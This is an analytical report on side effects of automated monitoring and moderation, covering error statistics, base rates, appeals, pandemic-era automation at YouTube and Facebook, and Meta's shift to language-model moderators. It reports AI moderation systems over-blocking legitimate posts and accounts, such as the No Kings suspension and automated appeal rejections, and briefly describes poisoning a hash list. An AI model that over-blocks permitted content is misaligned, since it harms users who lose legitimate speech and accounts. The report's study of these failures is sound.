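# Unintended side effects of automated monitoring and moderation systems

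## What counts as a side effect of automated monitoring

Automated monitoring is the use of software to watch content, people or events and to act when it detects something. Social networks run such software on posts and images, hospitals on patients' vital signs, welfare agencies on benefit claims, schools on student essays, and AI companies on conversations with their models. A monitoring system consists of the software and any human review and appeals process the operator has added. A side effect is a consequence of running the system that its operator did not aim for.

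Under that definition, a harm is still a side effect if the operator predicted it and judged it worth accepting. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, gives an example from ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Researchers at the unit tested classifiers that detect images of child sexual abuse on material already seized from suspects. They tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible and accepted wrong flags on 5 to 7% of the innocent images. The classifiers flag pictures of babies in nappies and of flowers. Nobody at the unit wants flowers flagged, but avoiding such errors would have meant missing more abuse.

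### From detector to appeal

A monitoring system has five connected parts. The detector scores each item or compares it with a list. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. The action may be a deletion, a ban, a refused payment or an alert to a nurse. Human reviewers may check a case before or after the action, or check only a sample of cases. An appeal lets the affected person contest the result.

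Detectors work by matching or by prediction. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) counts both as algorithmic moderation if the result leads to a decision such as a removal. A matching detector checks an item against a list of banned words or of hashes, which are short strings of data computed from known files. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so platforms generally prefer perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or recolours a picture. A predictive detector, now usually a machine-learning classifier, estimates whether an uncatalogued item belongs to some category.

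This report treats word lists and neural networks alike because the steps after detection are the same for both, and so is the harm when they fail. A filter that stops the word "association" because of its first three letters blocks something legitimate, just as a classifier that flags flowers does. List matching can do more damage per mistake, because the software repeats one person's error on every copy of an item.

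In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a parody of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed it. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes how this happened. The software recognised the picture correctly, but a human reviewer had mistakenly put it on the list for criminal organisations, although Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that list. The software then removed the picture automatically wherever it appeared. When this user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which was also wrong. Other users appealed too, and 210 of 215 appeals succeeded, yet the picture stayed on the list. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to an engineering team, but nobody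 had acted on it when the Board raised the case a month later.

A badly set threshold causes a different kind of mistake. Someone has to decide how similar two perceptual hashes must be for the software to count them as a match, and if the threshold is too loose, the software also matches pictures that merely resemble a banned one.

Meta, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, later reported that it was building ways to flag wrongly listed content for re-review and testing a "hygiene sweep" driven by appeals. Regulators have begun to write the same precautions into rules. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) cover the detection of intimate images shared without consent in Britain. Under the draft, a service should review the first match with any unverified hash rather than assume the image is illegal.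 It may take down later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology, but people should still check a suitable share. The service should also take reasonable steps to remove wrong hashes from the list, record in writing how it balanced wrong matches against missed ones, and review that balance at least every six months.

### Over-blocking, silent errors and feedback loops

Over-blocking means removing, refusing or restricting legitimate content or users. Whether a block is an error depends on the rule the operator meant to enforce. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested language models as moderators under different written criteria. Under one criterion, the models flagged harmless text with positive wording, which is clearly over-blocking. Under another, they blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures.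 The researchers counted those blocks as errors because their criterion allowed such requests, but acknowledged that many real services might reasonably block them.

Strictness that the operator intended is not a side effect. If a children's forum bans all swearing and its filter deletes a swear word, the filter has worked as intended, and anyone who objects is objecting to the policy. Intended strictness is harder to identify when the operator never wrote the rule down, or wrote a mild rule but runs the detector at a severe setting.

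Deliberate abuse falls outside the definition because somebody intended the effect. Gorwa and colleagues describe how a malicious user might poison a list of hashes by altering a forbidden image until its hash matches that of a harmless one, such as the Coca-Cola logo. Once the altered image is on the list, the software flags the logo too. Some cases involve both deliberate abuse and side effects. In 2024, according to Wilde, prosecutors at ZAC NRW declined to open around 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked innocent people's accounts and posted abuse material from them. The hijacking was deliberate, and the software flagged the pictures correctly. The suspicion that fell on the account holders was a side effect, as was the time prosecutors spent reading each referral before dropping it.

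A silent error is one that the operator, the affected person, or both get no sign of. For example, when a detector misses an image, the operator has no record of the miss, and a user whose post is hidden without notice may never find out.

In a feedback loop, a system's actions change the data later used to train or evaluate it or its successor. Suppose a platform trains its next classifier on the posts its current one removed. Political cartoons removed by mistake then enter the training set as examples of violations, and the new classifier removes more of them. It may still score well on the platform's tests, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

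### Error rates and thresholds

Statisticians measure such errors with a table called a confusion matrix, which sorts every item by what it really is and by whether the system flagged it. The one below is for an imaginary system that scans one billion images, of which one in a million breaks the rules. The system catches 95% of the violating images and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others.

| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
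|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 true positives (TP) | about 100,000 false positives (FP) | about 100,950 |
| Not flagged | 50 false negatives (FN) | about 999,899,000 true negatives (TN) | about 999,899,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Three ratios describe the errors:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that the system rightly flagged.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of innocent items that it flagged.
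- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of violating items that it missed. One minus this rate is the recall.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is 0.01%, but over 99% of flags are wrong.

A predictive detector generally gives violating items higher scores than innocent ones, but the two ranges of scores overlap. Lowering the threshold flags more items of both kinds, so the system misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the operator needs a detector that separates the two ranges better.

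Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured the trade-off between precision and recall on 540,000 hand-labelled tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, mainly because ordinary abuse and swearing closely resemble hate speech. The classifiers still ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. These figures imply that if a platform deleted everything in that top 3.2%, roughly one deletion in twenty would be of a hateful tweet, and half the hateful tweets would remain. The same ranking is useful as a queue for human reviewers, which is the use Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

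Detectors differ in quality. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of random posts, while four of the AI models flagged between 33% and 55% when given certain kinds of examples to follow. Google's Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% in every setting. Caution about flagging probably doesn't fully explain this low rate, since nearly all the models flagged over 90% of the posts in a separate set that moderators had acted on.

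### The base rate

In the example of the billion images, precision is 950 divided by 100,950, or 0.94%. More than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, although the detector wrongly flags only one innocent image in 10,000. This happens because the base rate, the share of all items that are what the system looks for, is very low. Innocent images outnumber violating ones by about a million to one, so wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

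Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The system handles 99.99% of images correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.9999%. Catching all 1,000 violating images would raise precision only to 0.99%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold. Axelsson (1999) made this point early on in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) applies the same arithmetic to the scanning of private messages, where an error rate of 0.01% across a billion messages means 100,000 extra alerts for people to check.

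The 1% in the example depends on its inputs, and real systems can do far better. In 2024, German federal police received 205,728 reports of suspected abuse material from the American clearing house for such reports. They classed 106,353 of them, just over half, as relevant under German criminal law, according to a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament. The comparison is loose because the reports had already passed through companies and the clearing house, and because a report can be classed as not relevant when national laws differ as well as when a detector makes a mistake.

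Precision thus depends on where the operator points the detector. With π for the base rate, TPR for the recall and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested how prevalence affects precision in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector treated sudden jumps in the price of a stock-index future as signs that an economic announcement had just come out, and they used official calendars to check whether one had. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one, 9.0% were false. On a range of mid-month business days, about one in ten of which had one, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision on the first two sets of dates would have predicted 95.5% for the third, but the measured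 figure was 18.3%. This was one detector on one financial instrument, but the formula relating precision to prevalence holds for any detector. A trial on material rich in violations is therefore almost no guide to precision in ordinary use. Tonneau and colleagues found the same gap in moderation, where no classifier was as reliable on representative tweets as curated benchmarks had suggested.

Small error rates also add up for each person. *FLAME* (2025), which describes a moderation tool for chatbots, calculates that a false positive rate of 1% per message gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm in a five-message chat, assuming errors are independent. In live use, the share of affected chats was about 1.8 times the rate per message, which is lower than the formula predicts but still higher than a test on single messages would show.

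### The missing-outcome problem

Calculating any of these ratios requires knowing the truth about every item, which an operator seldom does. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether a loan officer had been right to approve an applicant whom the software would have refused, but no such record existed when the officer refused an applicant whom the software would have approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. D'Amour adds that bad loans cost the lender money and show up in its books, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant and don't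 appear in the books. A lender that corrects only the errors it can see will gradually refuse more applicants.

The problem is milder with online content in one respect, because a removed post still exists and someone could reread it. But the operator has no way to know which posts to reread. Huang and colleagues note that false positives cannot be picked out from within a flagged set, since a detector that could tell them apart would not have flagged them.

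Items the system never flagged are even harder to check. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six posts in the sample, all correctly, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. The annotators found the 21 misses only because they also read unlabelled posts. Six labels are too few to establish the precision, and the paper reports many wrong labels in other samples.

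Operators often turn to appeals as a substitute for such checks. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by authors at Meta, shows that the number of successful appeals is a minimum for wrongful removals, however few people appeal, because the platform itself concedes that each of those removals was wrong. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, has promised an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 of them. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes. User reports similarly give a minimum for misses. If reports lead the platform to remove 140,000 items its software had left up, the software's recall cannot exceed about 88%. A low count of either kind doesn't prove that a system is accurate, since many people never appeal and a platform can lower its reversals by granting fewer appeals.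 In the Colombian case, the 210 successful appeals were only a minimum. Meta later reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon, and barred the Oversight Board from publishing how many there had been.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy but does not define accuracy. A platform may therefore count every decision that was not overturned as accurate. If it does, rejecting more complaints makes its tools look more accurate.

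The direct remedy is for people to review a sample of everything, including what the software let through. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) expects services to review some undetected content, found through user reports or sampling, and to use more human review when they have tuned a matching system to miss little. Sampling is less useful when violations are rare. Wilde holds that error rates can be measured for matching against a list of known images, but not for detecting uncatalogued abuse images, because no one can assemble a representative sample of them. That may be too strong in principle, since people can recognise violations in a random sample if they are allowed to look at it, but the practical obstacle is severe. If one image in a million is violating, a random sample of 540,000 images, equal to the number of tweets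 Tonneau's team labelled, would contain an average of about 0.5 violating images.

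## Social media platforms that replaced human moderators with software

Platforms rarely operate without human reviewers, so they rarely learn how much those reviewers contribute. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic forced several platforms to rely less on them. YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home, gave many of their decisions to software, and later published figures for the months before and after. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because outside circumstances, rather than researchers, caused the change. The effect of the switch to software is hard to isolate because both companies changed other things at the same time, and Facebook stopped collecting some of the numbers that would have measured it.

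### YouTube in 2020

YouTube had used machine learning to flag suspect videos and human reviewers to judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. With few reviewers left, the company let the software remove videos unchecked rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It knew that some legitimate videos would be removed. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

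YouTube expected some wrongful removals and tried to limit the harm. It assigned extra staff to appeals and generally withheld the strike, a penalty on the channel's record, when no person had reviewed the removal. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* noted that the number of channels YouTube closed stayed at roughly 2 million a quarter.

The table's figures for the end of 2019 come from YouTube, which gave them to the trade site Tubefilter (2020). The figures for early 2020 come from press accounts of YouTube's reports, and those for a later quarter come from Google's *Transparency Report* as it appeared in early 2025.

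| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Reinstatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | about half the next quarter's | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| Later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, YouTube's video removals roughly doubled and its reinstatements almost quadrupled, so it conceded about twice as many mistakes per removal as before. The 161,000 videos reinstated in the second quarter were 1.4% of that quarter's removals, so at least that share of removals was wrong. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, and people who had broken no rule presumably had more reason to appeal, so the 50% reinstatement rate among appealed removals doesn't mean that half of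 all removals were mistakes.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the loss of human reviewers, because YouTube lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time. The size of the jump also depends on the baseline. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the same months of 2019, which makes the 2020 total only 27% higher. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube also changed its counting rules in June 2020, when it stopped including appeals against measures such as age restrictions in its total, and corrected its reinstatement data for late 2019. A video taken down in one quarter may also be reinstated in the next.

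YouTube soon brought human moderators back, according to YouGov's summary of a *Financial Times* report that called the software over-zealous. The lower reinstatement rate in the later quarter may reflect better decisions, stricter review of appeals, or more appeals from people with weak cases. Appeals had risen from 2.9% to 4.1% of removals, which fits the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

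### Facebook without appeals

Facebook's figures for the same months are harder to interpret. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook could not always offer appeals that spring. It also could not calculate the prevalence of nudity or violent content, meaning their share of all content views. Users could still register disagreement with a removal. Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that staff reviewed these objections in aggregate and restored posts where they found a problem.

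Enforcement rose in some categories and fell in others. Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech between April and June, up from 9.6 million the quarter before. Rosen attributed the increase largely to better detection software, which the company had just expanded in English, Spanish and Burmese. Without a count of mistakes, outsiders cannot tell how many of the additional 12.9 million actions were correct.

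Over the same period, the number of suicide and self-injury items Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. Facebook relied on people to review this material, and their decisions helped the software find copies. Much of it was too graphic for reviewers to handle at home with their families around. Losing reviewers probably led Facebook to miss more of this content, and such misses are hard to notice. The pandemic cannot explain the whole decline, because the figure had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million by the end of March, and reviewers had left only that month.

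The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compared what happened to posts that Instagram and Facebook had removed as terrorist content. On Instagram, users appealed about 8,100 such removals in the first quarter and none in the second, when they could not appeal. Restorations fell from 690 to 70, although removals fell only from about 440,000 to 380,000. EFF concluded that many wrongly removed posts had probably not been restored.

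That is a reasonable reading of the Instagram figures, but Facebook's figures complicate it. Facebook restored 533,000 posts in this category in the second quarter, up from 199,200 in the first, and by EFF's own account the 533,000 were restored without an appeal. The company evidently found many errors some other way, perhaps through the aggregate signals Rosen described. Such signals can reveal a large batch of similar mistakes, but they are much less likely to help one person whose post the software misclassified in an unusual way.

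In 2020, EFF asked that the emergency measures be temporary. In July 2026, it wrote that automated moderation had become a permanent part of how platforms govern speech, and that many of the safeguards it had asked for were still missing.

### Meta's retreat from over-enforcement

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later conceded that its systems removed too much. It was taking down millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That would amount to hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

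In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Its software would keep searching for illegal and highly severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but the company would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Staff audited the automated systems, switched off those that made too many errors, and raised the thresholds on others. They also required several layers of review for some removals. Meta continued to proactively hide content such as bullying from teenagers.

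Meta reported that this had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% by the summer. Meta first published worldwide precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and continued the series in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The table shows the mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category that changed most clearly.

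| Period | Enforcement mistakes | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% | higher, no figure given in the summary |
| July–September 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
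| October–December 2025 | steady, apart from one brief surge | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Violent content took up about three times as large a share of views in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Meta attributed the first increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and the second to those efforts, adding that it had since taken steps to contain the rise. It attributed the third largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, and the 2026 increase to world events. Because the labelling changed partway through, the threefold figure probably overstates the real growth, but Meta accepts that at least some of the additional violent content resulted from its efforts to reduce wrongful removals.

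The Lebanese digital rights organisation SMEX objected that Meta's mistakes fell partly because the company was looking for fewer violations. A rough calculation supports this. If Meta used to make 1,000 removals and 15% were wrong, the midpoint of its December estimate, it made 150 mistakes. A 75% cut leaves about 38, which corresponds to about 380 removals if 10% are now wrong. On these assumptions, Meta removes over 60% less than before, and this accounts for most of the drop in mistakes. The calculation applies worldwide error rates to an American reduction, so better accuracy could account for more of the drop than it suggests. Removing less is also a legitimate way to make fewer mistakes, provided the company counts what it now leaves up.

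How large the remaining problem looks also depends on whether errors are given as a percentage or a count. Meta stressed that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale reported in the conservative outlet *The Post Millennial* that this came to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day.

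### Language models take over the review queue

While it was reducing enforcement, Meta was testing large language models as moderators, since they can apply a written policy to a post. Meta expected them to handle satire, slang and less common languages better than its older classifiers. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy the models across its apps over the next few years, in each case once they had consistently outperformed existing methods. It would rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would continue to play "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

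The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) attribute these figures to the *Financial Times*. The newspaper also expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

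Some of Meta's other results also improved. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in mid-2026. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% over the first half of 2026, a drop Meta credited to language models. However, Meta had also begun to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If the enforcement and measurement models miss the same content, that content appears in neither figure.

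The 13% is an average, and the improvement probably varies widely by category. In March, Meta reported that its new systems made over 60% fewer mistakes than review teams on adult sexual solicitation, while catching twice as much of it. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the models must have improved on people by less than 13% in other categories, and may have done worse than people in some.

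### The No Kings suspension

On October 17, 2026, protesters against President Trump gathered across the United States under the name No Kings. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the protests, Meta suspended the organisers' main Instagram account. DeFrank reported its disappearance the same day in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (2026). According to Wallace, the account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours. The coalition also said it had received reports of restrictions on its hashtag and on posts about early voting.

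Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, first blamed the suspension of the No Kings Instagram account on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Stone instead said that a tool linked to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) gives the speed as roughly four times that of a person browsing. Instagram's engineers had traced the suspension to this "reading" activity, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) quotes Stone as saying that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human browsing our systems". Stone apologised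 for the error.

One explanation describes posting a lot and the other describes reading a lot. The company may have given the wrong cause first and corrected it overnight because it was investigating in a hurry. But the change gave people who already suspected political censorship little reason to believe the second explanation.

If the second explanation is right, the detector was a security system that measured how fast an account made requests rather than judging content. It was partly correct, because a machine was doing the reading. The mistake was to take a well-known political account offline on that basis alone, before anyone had looked at it. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether language models moderate posts better than people do, but it does count against automatically suspending prominent accounts without a prior human check, whatever kind of detector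 triggers the suspension.

### The Brazilian election case

A week before the No Kings protests, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took Meta to the country's Superior Electoral Court, in a dispute Wallace describes in detail. The campaign alleged that Meta's systems favoured Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited faults in Meta's automatic translation, which had turned commenters' name for Bolsonaro, "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), into "future president". The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

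On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later the court found Meta's answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case with complaints of its own.

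Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But an accidental fault can easily hurt one side more, because rival campaigns write different posts and a faulty rule affects those that resemble its targets. Even so, Meta's explanation does not fully answer the complaint, because the court had ordered equal treatment and software can treat candidates unequally without anyone intending it. To settle the matter, the court would need to know how often each system acted wrongly on each campaign's posts. Prosecutors said Meta had not properly explained how its AI tool treated content about the two candidates.

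Lula won the runoff on October 25 with 51.8% of valid votes. In early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit over account blocks. Wallace also reports that a candidate for the US Senate in Florida faced restrictions that autumn, which Meta again attributed to its systems. In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had warned that relying mainly on crowdsourced and automated oversight during a fast-moving election was "an untested proposition".

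### Appeals decided by software

Most people who lose an account cannot go to court or attract a reporter's attention. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the *New York Times*. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later she received an automated reply rejecting the appeal and ruling out another review. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again within days over copyright, and restored it a second time. Other owners faced accusations as serious as child exploitation. More than 60,000 users signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

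Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised, and repeated the figures of 13% and 10%. Errors by an old classifier are not evidence against its replacement. In Constantin's account, however, Roberts defended the bans but did not explain the appeals. In March, Meta had named appeals against disabled accounts as an example of work in which people would keep a key role. It later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did that work.

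An appeal corrects errors only if the second judge tends to be right where the first was wrong. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 50 people and all of them appeal. A human reviewer who examines the evidence afresh and repeats the mistake in one case out of five would reinstate 40 of them. Software similar to the original system and using the same data might repeat the mistake in four cases out of five and reinstate only 10. Anyone who took a low reinstatement rate as a sign of accuracy would therefore prefer the software, even though it corrects fewer errors.

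In November 2026 Meta employees described similar difficulties to the *Guardian*, as summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem found that Meta had disbanded their teams. Another said that users with complicated cases now struggled to reach anyone able to help, even if they knew someone at the company.

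Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, that claims of politically motivated enforcement were baseless, and that people could appeal. It also said its latest tests showed the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average". The anonymous employees, whose company is cutting jobs, gave no error rates and may have seen an unrepresentative share of failures. But their accounts and Meta's average could both be accurate.

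### Average errors and bursts

If a platform's human reviewers make one million moderation decisions a day and get 10% of them wrong, they make 100,000 errors a day on average. If those errors are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300, so it falls between 99,000 and 101,000 on nearly every day.

The platform now replaces the reviewers with a language model that averages 87,000 errors a day, 13% fewer than the reviewers made. On 29 days out of 30, it makes 80,000. On the remaining day, after an update, it misclassifies a popular protest slogan as a threat and removes posts that contain it. It makes 290,000 errors that day, which brings the monthly average to 87,000.

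| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 100,000 | 87,000 |
| Errors on an ordinary day | about 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Errors on the worst day of 30 | about 101,000 | 290,000 |
| Errors over 30 days | 3,000,000 | 2,610,000 |

The model makes fewer errors than the reviewers over the month and on almost every day, but its worst day is nearly three times as bad as theirs. The harm is also concentrated on supporters of one protest. If 300,000 posts carried the protest's slogan and all 210,000 extra errors fell on them, the model wrongly removed at least 70% of those posts.

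The general formula for the variance of the number of errors is:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of decisions, p the average error rate, and ρ the correlation between errors on any two decisions made on the same day. If errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the standard deviation would be about 280 errors a day. In the example ρ is only about 0.018, but because n is a million, the standard deviation rises to about 38,000. A test that compares people and models on a sample of past posts estimates p but gives almost no information about ρ, which depends on how errors cluster when an update goes wrong or a new slogan appears.

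The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post, even though the image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. After Meta updated its software to recognise such context, the software sent human reviewers 2,500 posts in 30 days that it would previously have removed. The Board also warns that automated decisions come so quickly that violations can accumulate and lead to an account being disabled, so a user can lose an account because the software repeats a single error.

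Human reviewers don't make fully independent mistakes either, because they work from shared instructions. In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, software multiplied one person's error. Identical errors can also be easier to correct, since staff who find the cause can reverse all of them at once, while thousands of unrelated human misjudgements may never be found. But corrections can come too late. An account restored after 90 minutes was still unavailable at the height of a protest, and Meta's promise of human review within two hours in Brazil covered only the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns.

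Meta's reports describe one surge in mistakes, in the last quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". The error rate otherwise held steady. A doubling that lasted three days would add only about 3% to a quarter's mistakes. Meta would have to publish daily error counts by language and topic to show how large such surges are and whom they affect.

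## Image matching and wrongful account bans

When software wrongly closes an account, the user can lose years of messages, contacts and photographs, not just a single post. A company may close an account over one picture if it believes the picture shows the sexual abuse of a child. American companies that find such a picture must also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police around the world. The type of detector affects which innocent users are at risk and whether a human reviewer is likely to notice the mistake.

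### How software recognises an image

An exact match relies on a cryptographic hash such as MD5. Two different pictures practically never share a hash by accident, so when an exact match flags an innocent user, the software has almost certainly identified the file correctly. Instead, someone may have put a harmless picture on the list, or the picture may belong there but the user could not have known. In donn's forum thread *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, one participant said that the chat service Discord had banned people who reposted an innocuous-looking picture from Twitter that was a frame from an abuse video.

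Perceptual hashes also detect altered copies, but they produce some false matches. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, is the industry standard. Another, PDQ, turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros. Software counts the positions at which two hashes differ and treats the pictures as the same if the count is low enough. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. The probability that they differed in 31 positions or fewer, about 12 standard deviations below the average, would be roughly 1 in 10³⁷. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) reports more than 29 million hashes of abuse material in databases worldwide. Under the same assumption, a company could compare billions of uploads with all of them and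 expect no accidental matches.

The bits in a real picture's perceptual hash aren't independent. The hash reflects the coarse pattern of light and dark, so pictures with simple or repetitive layouts can have similar hashes even when they show different things. The typical false positive is a picture with a similar layout, and a person can usually dismiss it at a glance.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for reporting child sexual abuse images, defends hash matching as mature technology. In *Separating fact from fiction*, it writes that if a picture's hash, a number computed from the image, is in the database, "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused". That is true only if every entry in the database is correct and the match is exact or very close.

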